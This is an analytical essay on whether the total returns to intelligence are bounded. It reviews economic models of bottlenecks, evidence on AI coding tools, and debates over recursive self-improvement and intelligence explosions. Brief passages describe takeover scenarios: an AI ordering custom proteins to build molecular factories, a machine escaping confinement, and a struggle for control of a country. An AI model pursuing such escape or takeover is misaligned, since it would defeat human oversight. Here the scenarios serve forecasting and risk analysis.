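The speed of the outside world mainly limits how soon results arrive, rather than how much intelligence can achieve in total. Suppose a research project takes nine years of thinking and three years of waiting for experiments. Instant thinking would cut it from twelve years to three, so greater intelligence could make it at most four times as fast. But with enough laboratories, many copies of a machine could run a hundred such projects at once and have the results of all of them after three years.

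Constraints from humans also depend on the machine's goals. Amodei assumes an aligned AI, one that wouldn't want to break laws or harm people. A machine that didn't care about the rules for clinical trials could ignore them if it had the means, so these constraints limit how much good a well-behaved machine could do more than they limit how powerful a dangerous one could be.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways round most of the limits over time. A machine could develop laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. Only limits such as physical laws are absolute. His main example is biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of progress. He thinks enough talented researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often. The same few people often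 make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

This is reasonable evidence that talented biologists are scarce, but hindsight makes discoveries look easier than they were. The evidence also concerns talent within the human range, so it can't show how soon a much more intelligent machine would run into the other limits.

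Amodei accepts that there are "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" but still expects a large total return. He thinks powerful AI could defeat most diseases within five to ten years if everything goes well. A commenter on *Dario Amodei: Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion page on LessWrong, thinks he still overstates the limits, and doesn't see how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks.

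### Intelligence and physical work

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use a standard economic model to formalize the case for a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve. In their model, intelligence helps effectors waste less. Effectors are the things that physically change the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Once an excavator digs as well as its engine and shovel allow, a better driver can't make it dig faster.

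In their model, the economy combines physical input $P$ with intelligence $I$ to produce output $Y$:

$$Y=\left[\tau P^{\rho}+(1-\tau)I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The weight $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets how important physical input is, and $\rho$ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert $\rho$ into the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$. When this elasticity is below 1, $\rho$ is negative and the two inputs are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

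If $\rho$ is negative and $P$ stays fixed, the term $I^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of

$$\tau^{1/\rho}P$$

The table starts from $P=I=1$, which gives an output of 1, and then increases only intelligence. It uses $\tau=0.5$ throughout.

| $\rho$ | Elasticity of substitution | Output at $I=10$ | Output at $I=100$ | Output at $I=1000$ | Ceiling |
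|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.67 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

(At $\rho=0$ the formula as written breaks down, but output approaches $\sqrt{PI}$ as $\rho$ approaches 0.)

In every row, returns to intelligence start at 0.5 per unit and diminish from there. The row with $\rho=-1$ is the low-ceiling curve from the earlier comparison of five curves, and the row with $\rho=0$ is the square root. The same economic model can therefore produce a very small or very large total, depending on $\rho$.

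Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between physical input and intelligence, so $\rho$ is about −0.67. With a weight of $\tau=0.5$, unlimited intelligence would multiply output by 2.8. It would multiply output by 6.1 if $\tau$ were 0.3, and by 1.7 if $\tau$ were 0.7. They say economists find such weights hard to estimate, and they use illustrative values.

They also say that nobody has measured $\rho$ directly. The figure of 0.6 is the elasticity between capital and labour in American manufacturing, which they borrow because capital is more like physical input and labour more like intelligence. This is a loose match, since factory workers also lift and carry things, and some capital consists of computers. Even if the match were perfect, the figure would describe only how firms respond to ordinary changes in the amounts of capital and labour. Using it to predict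 the effect of a thousandfold increase in intelligence assumes that the elasticity stays the same over that whole range.

Better software can replace some physical inputs, as when a video call replaces a flight. Kording and Marinescu recognise that technological progress could turn physical tasks into virtual ones and so raise the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical inputs over time. If that elasticity rose above 1, physical inputs would no longer put a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve.

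The model has a second source of diminishing returns in the stage where AI systems and workers produce intelligence. Kording and Marinescu give this stage returns to scale of 0.94, the figure for professional services, so doubling both AI and workers multiplies intelligence by about 1.9. They set the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour at 2.2, which means AI can replace people fairly easily in these tasks. Both numbers affect how quickly the economy approaches the ceiling for a given amount of physical input, but not the ceiling itself.

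### Is there evidence of a ceiling?

Kording and Marinescu cite evidence for what they call intelligence saturation. Cognitive ability stops rising with wages among top earners in Sweden, and research productivity has fallen in many fields. Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. Early studies found that chatbots also saved little time. Humlum and Vestergaard found savings of about 3% among Danish workers who used them, and Bick and colleagues put the savings at 5.4% for American users and 1.4% for all workers.

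All of this fits diminishing returns, and Kording and Marinescu claim only that it is "consistent with" saturation. But it fits the table's rows without a ceiling just as well. When intelligence grows tenfold in the table, output roughly doubles with a ceiling ($\rho = -0.67$) and roughly triples without one ($\rho = 0$). Returns diminish in both cases, so we can't infer from diminishing returns alone whether a ceiling exists.

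The record of computing shows how hard it is to distinguish diminishing marginal returns from a ceiling on total returns. Suppose the amount of computing grows by 40% a year and adds one percentage point to economic growth every year. Each additional unit of computing adds less than the one before, but the total gain keeps growing. If there were a ceiling, computing's contribution to growth would shrink toward zero. That contribution has shrunk since its peak, which slightly favors a ceiling, but it could also have shrunk because most firms already had computers and were buying fewer new ones.

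The early results for chatbots are even less informative about the shape of the curve. Bick and colleagues used interviews from August and November 2024, when the models were far weaker than they are now and many people had just started using them. Small savings then could mean that intelligence hardly helps, that the chatbots had too little of it, or that firms hadn't yet changed how they worked.

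To show saturation, economists would need to observe a large increase in intelligence while other inputs stayed about the same, and find that the percentage gain from each further doubling was falling towards zero.

### Research that machines can only partly do

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applied Amodei's question about marginal returns to research. In his model, a research project consists of many tasks. Machines do a share $\gamma$ of them and people do the rest. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks to make progress as quickly as possible.

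A negative number $\theta$ sets how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. When $\theta=-1$, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the work done on each task. The harmonic mean of two numbers is low if either is low. The harmonic mean of 1 and 1 is 1, and that of 1 and a billion is only about 2.

Let $C$ be the machines' cost advantage, which is how much more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person on the tasks that machines do. At cost parity, $C=1$. If $\theta=-1$, the speed of research compared with its speed at parity is

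$$S=\frac{1}{\left(\dfrac{\gamma}{\sqrt{C}}+1-\gamma\right)^2}$$

A smarter machine raises $C$, but so does a cheaper one, so Jones's measure of "machine intelligence" covers how much work machines do as well as how well they think. For various shares of tasks, the speeds are:

| Cost advantage | Machines do 50% of tasks | Machines do 90% | Machines do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 28 | 84 |
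| 10,000 | 3.9 | 84 | 2,525 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

Research would reach the ceiling of 100 times its original speed if machines did their 90% of the tasks perfectly and at no cost. With the same spending on each human task, the remaining 10% would limit the laboratory to ten times its original speed. The laboratory can also shift its whole budget to that 10%, which buys ten times as much human work and makes research another ten times as fast.

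Jones proves that the elasticity of research progress with respect to machine intelligence equals the machines' share of spending. When machines do 90% of the tasks at cost parity, they account for 90% of spending, so making them 1% better speeds up research by 0.9%. As machines improve, the laboratory needs to spend less on them, and their share falls to 47% at a 100-fold cost advantage and 8% at a 10,000-fold advantage. At that point, another 1% improvement speeds up research by only 0.08%.

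The marginal return also falls towards zero when machines do only half of the tasks, but the ceiling is then 4, compared with 100 when they do 90%.

Jones starts from current research spending. In rich countries, about two thirds of it goes on labour and about a third on machines and everything else. With $\theta=-1$, unlimited improvement in everything other than labour would make research only 2.25 times as fast, because $(2/3)^{-2}=2.25$. Much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and equipment such as microscopes. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, research would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

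The ceiling rises when AI also takes over people's tasks. With unlimited intelligence, research would be four times as fast if AI took over a quarter of those tasks, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90%. These figures are consistent with the ceilings in the table, although the starting points differ. In Jones's example, people begin with half of all tasks and, in the 90% case, end with 5%. Starting from cost parity, that would give a ceiling of 400. But the machines in his example start with a cost advantage of 4, which already makes research 1.78 times as fast as at parity, so the ceiling is 400 divided by 1.78, or 225.

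Intelligence and automation are each much less useful alone than together. In the same example, unlimited intelligence at the machines' current tasks gives a speed-up of 2.25, and so does letting machines take over every task without getting any better. If machines took over every task and also had unlimited intelligence, the speed-up would have no limit.

Jones concludes that Amodei's country of geniuses couldn't make research ten times as fast if more than about half of people's research tasks couldn't be done on a computer. This follows from his assumptions, but it depends on the value of $\theta$. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) studied hundreds of fields and estimated $\theta$ at about −1 in the median field, but they compared people on research teams, not machines. If $\theta$ were −0.5, the ceilings in the table would rise from 4 to 8 and from 100 to 1,000.

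He also points out that computers have enormously sped up some research tasks, but not whole fields. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly that much. This is good evidence that other tasks hold economics back. It is weaker evidence about what would limit a machine that could also choose the questions, write the papers and design the next study, since ordinary computers never took over those tasks.

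In the model, machines' ability and their share of tasks are separate numbers, but a more intelligent machine can usually do more kinds of task. Suppose that machines do half of the tasks at cost parity, 90% when their cost advantage reaches 100, and 99% when it reaches 10,000. The speed of research then goes from 1 to 28 to 2,525. It rises by 0.27 per unit of cost advantage over the first stretch and by 0.25 over the second, so returns hardly diminish, even though every column of the table has a ceiling. These numbers are invented, and machines may be unable to do some tasks for a very long time. But we can't use a ceiling calculated from today's division of labour to work out what a machine could do if it were intelligent enough to change that division.

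### Writing code and releasing software

Software is a good place to look for such ceilings, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who began to use an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the pair's activity changed.

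The tools belong to three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. "Sync" agents write and edit code while the developer supervises. "Async" agents work on a task alone and then return their work for review. The table shows the effects of autocomplete and sync agents 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted them. Commits are bundles of related changes, and pull requests are proposals to merge changes into a project's main code.

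| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Sync agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With all three generations together, commits rose by about 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. The gains shrink from commits to releases because someone still has to review the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready.

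Demirer and colleagues fitted an economic model to the figures for autocomplete. In the model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with more human work. The best fit has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, even lower than the 0.6 that Kording and Marinescu used, so extra code is a very poor substitute for the work that comes after it.

With these numbers, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. Autocomplete roughly tripled the amount of code, which already raises releases by 9.1% in the fitted model. A perfect autocomplete tool would therefore have raised releases only slightly more, as long as people did the same amount of work at the later stages.

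Yet developers who adopted sync agents released about 20% more software. These agents write more code and also help with commits and pull requests. An estimate of the ceiling based on developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 could have been right about autocomplete but badly wrong about AI as a whole. Similarly, in Jones's model, a ceiling limits the gains from better machines, but it rises as machines take over more tasks.

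The exact effects are uncertain because developers chose when to adopt each tool and may have done so at the start of a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI. Their commits rose by 23%, well below the 109% for sync agents. Docker itself may have caused some of that rise, but it suggests that part of the gain measured for AI tools could come from developers being busier. The study may also miss some releases, since a large project can take longer than 30 weeks to finish.

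Releasing software doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Between 2023 and early 2025, developers added 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store. By April 2026 they were adding about 100,000. But the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether users have no time to find them.

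If users' attention is the bottleneck, the private return to intelligence could be much larger than the social return. Better apps might barely increase the time people spend on their phones, but a developer whose app was much better than the rest could still take most of the users.

### When the other inputs grow

Economists distinguish the short run, in which some inputs stay fixed, from the long run, in which they can change. The ceiling in Kording and Marinescu's model is a short-run limit, because it rises in proportion to physical input.

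Physical input would probably grow even without robots. About 30% of American workers do physical jobs by Kording and Marinescu's definition. If AI took over all the other work and everyone moved into physical jobs, the physical workforce would more than triple. The supply of capital, which includes machines and buildings, grew by 3.4% a year in the United States between 1987 and 2024, enough to double it in about 21 years. But in Kording and Marinescu's model, physical capital and physical labour are complements too, so adding machines eventually leaves too few people to work with them.

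Robots could remove that shortage. Kording and Marinescu expect slow progress, and note that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, with the decline now slowing considerably. The price of AI is falling much faster, and they say it halves roughly every six months. Most robots also can't yet do most physical jobs, though better AI could let them do more with the same bodies.

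An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose robots can do all physical work, and an economy with 100 machines produces 100 units of output a year. It uses a tenth of its output to build new machines, at one unit each, and a twentieth of its machines wear out each year. The stock gains 10 machines and loses 5 in the first year, so it grows by 5% a year. Now suppose intelligence doubles the output of any given stock of machines but can never raise it further. The stock gains 20 machines and loses 5 in the first year, so it grows by 15% a year. After 20 years, the economy has about six times as many machines as it would otherwise have had, and about twelve times the output.

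In this example, intelligence can only double what a given stock of machines produces. But the extra output pays for more machines, which raises the limit every year. This couldn't continue forever, because the economy would eventually run short of energy, materials or land. Output might grow twentyfold or hundredfold first, though, which would still be a very large total return.

Jones makes the related point that modest accelerations add up over time. If AI takes over half of the non-labour tasks and none of the human ones, he puts the ceiling on technological progress at 1.44 times its current speed. At that ceiling, growth would rise from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. After 150 years, people would be about 47 times as rich as they are now, instead of about 15 times.

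He doesn't expect a single improvement in AI to keep growth that high, because each advance tends to make the next one harder, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips. The initial acceleration would therefore be larger than the lasting one. Bottlenecks also occur at two levels, with slow tasks holding back each field of research and slow fields holding back the whole economy. Similarly, a patient cured of heart disease may still die of cancer.

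How much these limits matter depends on how long we are willing to wait. In Amodei's example of particle physics, a superintelligent machine working with existing data might do little better than today's physicists. It could help them build a bigger accelerator, but that would still take years. Once the new results came in, its extra intelligence might add a great deal to the field.

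## Does runaway self-improvement depend on marginal or total returns?

Designing AI systems takes intelligence, so a machine that was intelligent enough could help design a more intelligent one, which could then do the same. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to far surpass people at every intellectual activity would set off an "intelligence explosion" in this way.

Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how much each gain in intelligence adds to the next. This is a question about marginal returns in the stage from resources to intelligence, where machines now supply some of the research effort. The final machine's power is a total, which depends on where the process stops and on the curve from intelligence to power, $P(x)$. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) points out that if power means the capacity to act in the real world, a machine might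 be extremely intelligent without having any power.

### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument needs an assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the "proportionality thesis". The thesis is that whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, it gets better at designing intelligent systems by the same proportion. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 73rd successor will be more than a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine.

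Chalmers recognised that the thesis might fail. Perhaps a 10% gain would lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total gain of about 21%. Intelligence might also be a poor guide to the ability to design intelligent systems.

His evidence for the thesis was that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

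The thesis also doesn't determine how fast self-improvement would happen. Those 73 generations would take 73 years if each took a year, or about 17 months if each took a week.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. What matters in a reactor is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to, on average. If the number is below one, the chain reaction dies out, and if it is above one, the reaction grows exponentially. He describes three cases for AI:

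- **Fizzle.** Each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, so self-improvement soon peters out.
- **Combustion.** Each improvement leads to slightly more than one. AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, which the economist Robin Hanson thought might come to double in size every month to every year.
- **Explosion.** Each improvement leads to far more than one, and quickly. A single AI leaves everyone else behind.

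The argument that self-improvement will fizzle out is that, for most interesting computing problems, the work required grows exponentially with performance. An AI that puts work $w$ into improving itself then gains $\log(w)$. If it reinvests the gain, it gets $\log(w+\log(w))$, then $\log(w+\log(w+\log(w)))$, and so on. With $w=100$ and natural logarithms, the sequence goes 4.605, 4.650, 4.651 and then barely changes. It converges so fast because, near $w=100$, one more unit of work adds only about a hundredth of a unit of performance, so each change in the sequence is about a hundredth of the change before it.

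Only the feedback has run out here. If human researchers or bigger computers raised $w$ to a million, the AI's gain would rise to 13.8, because a logarithm has no ceiling. A fizzle can also multiply an improvement many times before it ends. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements of the same size, the total comes to

$$1+0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots=10$$

At 0.99 the total is 100. Walsh's example, in which each gain is half the last, is the case of 0.5.

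Yudkowsky's scenarios for the three cases combine the two stages. In the fizzle, people build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but it achieves much less than he did because science has run out of easy discoveries. The return from intelligence to results could be this low even if the machine could easily make itself cleverer. In the explosion, the AI orders custom proteins from laboratories by e-mail and uses them to build molecular factories, but this plan could fail however fast the AI improved itself.

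### A growth equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for feedback of this kind. If $A$ is the capability of AI systems, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^r$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall speed, and the exponent $r$ (unrelated to the $r$ that stood for resources earlier) sets how strongly present capability affects further progress. If $A$ starts at 1 and $k=1$, the solution for any $r$ other than 1 is

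$$A(t)=\left[1+(1-r)t\right]^{1/(1-r)}$$

| $r$ | As capability rises, progress | $A$ at $t=10$ | $A$ at $t=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | slows down | 4.6 | 14 |
| 0 | stays at the same speed | 11 | 101 |
| 0.5 | speeds up, but by a falling percentage of $A$ | 36 | 2,601 |
| 1 | is a constant percentage of $A$ | 22,000 | about $3\times10^{43}$ |
| 2 | is a rising percentage of $A$ | infinite from $t=1$ | – |

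When $r$ is below 1 there is no explosion, because each doubling takes longer than the one before, about 1.4 times as long when $r=0.5$. Capability still passes every level eventually. With $r=-1$, a machine with twice the capability improves only half as fast, but capability still reaches 4.6 times its starting level by $t=10$. Whether that is slow or fast in the real world depends on how long one unit of time is.

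In this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. If the rate of progress is $A\log A$ instead, capability still grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. Starting from 2, it reaches 6.6 at $t=1$, 168 at $t=2$ and 1.1 million at $t=3$. He thinks this formula could apply if $A$ counts AI researchers and each one contributes a little more when there are more colleagues to learn from.

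### How long each round takes

Self-improvement happens in rounds, since a model has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so capability can't reach infinity by then, no matter how large each improvement is.

The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows how much this time matters. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that with the same return but no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

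In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the computers they are improving. If they take two years to double the speed of computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and computing becomes infinitely fast after four years. Ord doubts that the time between generations could get anywhere near zero, because making chips and training models each take some minimum time. A minimum would keep the total gain finite, but the gain could still be enormous. If no doubling could take less than a month, computers would be 64 times as fast as at the start after four years, and about 260,000 times as fast a year later.

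Capability could also grow without limit if each round of self-improvement added less than the one before. If the rounds add 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in Yampolskiy's harmonic series, and each takes half as long as the previous one, capability passes every finite level within a fixed time. This is possible only mathematically, because the rounds would soon have to be shorter than any physical process.

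Ord expects real growth to reach a ceiling, perhaps well below the limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than other kinds of program. A shortage of training data could stop progress even earlier. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as machines take over research, settle at a faster exponential rate once rounds of improvement can't get any shorter, and then level off.

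### Does research get harder too quickly?

Thorstad argues against a strong version of the singularity hypothesis, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that bottlenecks and physical limits usually stop rapid growth. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. In his view, machines would face the same problem because the remaining discoveries are harder to make, no matter who is looking for them.

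He is probably right that AI research will get harder, but progress slows only if difficulty rises faster than research effort. Ord explains this with a model adapted from the economist Charles Jones. When AI does all the research and the amount of computing is fixed, the exponent in the growth equation is

$$r=1+\lambda-\beta$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much adding researchers speeds up research. Growth is explosive whenever $\lambda > \beta$, even though every discovery is harder than the last.

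Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity for computer chips. But an 18-fold increase in research effort offset that fall while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. If $\lambda$ is 1, these figures imply that $\beta$ is only about 0.19 and $r$ is about 1.8. Chip research would therefore have been explosive if each doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort. It didn't, because people did the research, and putting more transistors on a chip doesn't increase the number of engineers.

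Thorstad also doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. He cites a 2022 survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If doubling computing power yields much less than double the useful research, the feedback is weaker than assumed in the calculation for chips.

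However, the evidence from chess depends on the scale used to measure skill. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The feedback depends on how much better a machine has become at AI research, which neither scale measures.

*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics that Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote, also defends a weaker version of the hypothesis, arguing that it is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

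Thorstad argues that defenders of an explosion haven't given strong enough evidence for it, not that it is impossible. His objection to Turing, that returns at one point can't show what happens later, also applies to his own evidence. Ord proves that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole curve, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule it out without strong assumptions about the curve's shape.

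### Is the feedback strong enough now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates from recent data whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. In its model, more capable AI increases research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient, which in turn makes AI more capable. Progress accelerates by itself if the elasticities along this loop multiply to more than 1.

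They assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling each year, so 1% more effort goes with about 1% more efficiency. They also estimate that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. The remaining number, $\varepsilon$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The condition is then

$$1\times6.5\times\varepsilon>1$$

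so each point must increase research effort by at least 15%. One point is about the difference between the Anthropic models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey by Anthropic, its own staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. That is 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have meant a gain of about nine times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is itself very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

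The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% implied by Anthropic's survey. Cunningham and colleagues stress that they have almost no direct evidence about $\varepsilon$.

They do think the feedback is getting stronger, partly because of what the laboratories report about themselves. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, and says Claude did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI says the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. These companies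 have an interest in making their models look useful. Code and computing are also inputs to research, and much more code can lead to only a little more finished software.

Even if the feedback passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's share to zero would double overall efficiency, and then progress would stall. The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as optimising code or proving theorems. AI could improve very quickly at these without improving much at the messier work that most of the economy depends on.

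### From explosions to power

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) uses an equation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the growth of intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort and difficulty both rise linearly with intelligence, growth settles at a constant rate. Benthall writes that there would then be "no intelligence explosion and therefore much less catastrophic AI risk".

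But the equation doesn't specify the constant rate. A machine's growth would be linear whether it gained a human's worth of intelligence every century or every day. Benthall also argues that a machine can't get much better at prediction just by rewriting itself, because it needs faster hardware and better data. This is a good reason to doubt that a program on one computer could undergo an intelligence explosion overnight, but it doesn't limit a machine whose owners keep improving its hardware and data.

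Thorstad argues more carefully that without the singularity hypothesis, people who fear a catastrophe have to show separately that machines would be powerful enough to cause one. He adds that slower progress would give rivals time to compete and everyone else time to react. This is fair, but machines could also become very powerful gradually. Ord points out that if AI made AI research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

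The speed of progress does affect how powerful a machine is compared with its rivals. If capability doubles every year, a developer three months behind the leader has 84% of the leader's capability. If progress is ten times as fast, a developer three months behind has 18%.

An explosion wouldn't make a machine's power unlimited, because the growth could stop at a low level, and the capability that exploded could be narrow. Some measures can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before making a mistake, which becomes infinite once the system is perfectly reliable at a given kind of task.

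An explosion in general intelligence would not change the curve from intelligence to power. On the low-ceiling curve from the earlier comparison, a machine whose intelligence rose from 1 to 1,000 in a week would have twice the power of a human. On the high-ceiling curve, a machine that improved at a constant speed and reached only 11 would have nearly 11 times the power of a human.

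## Which arguments about AI power confuse the two claims?

Sceptics about AI often argue that the total returns to intelligence are small because marginal returns are falling or because AI has been disappointing so far. People who expect AI to be extremely powerful sometimes make the opposite mistake and assume that the next gain in intelligence will bring as much power as an earlier one did. Most of these arguments contain some truth, and a narrower version is usually defensible.

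### Hard problems and more computing

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. For some problems it grows so fast that a computer can solve small cases but not slightly larger ones. The writer Ramez Naam used this to argue against a sudden singularity. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, used it to argue that mathematicians need never fear for lack of work. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, turned such remarks into an explicit argument, which runs roughly as follows:

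1. Most tasks that matter are hard in this sense.
2. Even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than other agents can.
3. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, with small long-term consequences.
4. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together will have only small consequences.

The fourth step is a conclusion about total returns based only on marginal returns. If each of a billion machines added one ten-millionth of current world output, together they would add a hundred times current world output.

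The second step depends on how fast the work grows. Suppose a person can solve problems up to size 50 in a day, and a machine can do a million times as much computing in that time:

| Work needed for a problem of size $n$ grows as | Largest problem the machine can solve in a day |
|---|---|
| $n$ | 50,000,000 |
| $n^2$ | 50,000 |
| $n^3$ | 5,000 |
| $2^n$ | 70 |

The machine's lead looks slight only in the last row, and even a slight lead can matter a lot. In a board game where looking one move further ahead takes six times the computing, a player with a million times as much computing as its opponent can look between seven and eight moves further ahead. If the opponent could see only five moves ahead, it would have little chance.

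Many proofs of difficulty also concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving the hardest problems efficiently, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours. Myhrvold's own examples of chess and Go weaken his argument, because both are also computationally hard and machines beat people at them.

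A LessWrong commenter on *Complexity no bar to AI* replies that complexity is still "a decent heuristic", especially for typical cases and approximate answers. This seems right, but it makes the argument depend on the task, and no one has proved how hard most of the tasks that bring power are.

Gwern also argues that small advantages can decide outcomes. By his calculation, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, the program would have won 99.8% of five-game matches. A much smaller advantage can be decisive when there are many contests. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each contest will win a majority of 101 contests about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 contests about 99.9% of the time.

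This part of the reply needs its own evidence. Chess involves little luck, and the loser can play again. A struggle for control of a country might happen only once, in which case a side with a 55% chance of winning still has a 45% chance of losing. Advantages also compound only if their holder can reinvest the gains before rivals catch up. Gwern's examples include horse races, investment and shipping companies with thin profit margins, where small differences are known to matter.

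He also says that a machine facing a harder problem could use more computing power. Someone might confine it to a single computer, but he responds to this objection by asking how intelligent it could be if it couldn't get out. Whether it gets out, though, may depend more on how secure the computer is than on how intelligent the machine is.

Gwern accepts that anyone who argues on these grounds that AI's abilities are limited needs "a much more detailed analysis", which would connect performance on many tasks to economic, military and social outcomes. Anyone who argues that AI's advantages would be large needs the same analysis, because refuting an argument that the total returns to intelligence are small doesn't show that they are large.

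Naam's conclusion was narrower than the one Gwern attacks. Naam argued that an AI wouldn't make itself godlike "in the blink of an eye". He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The successor would be about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as intelligent as the team, and 1.4 is 70% of 2.

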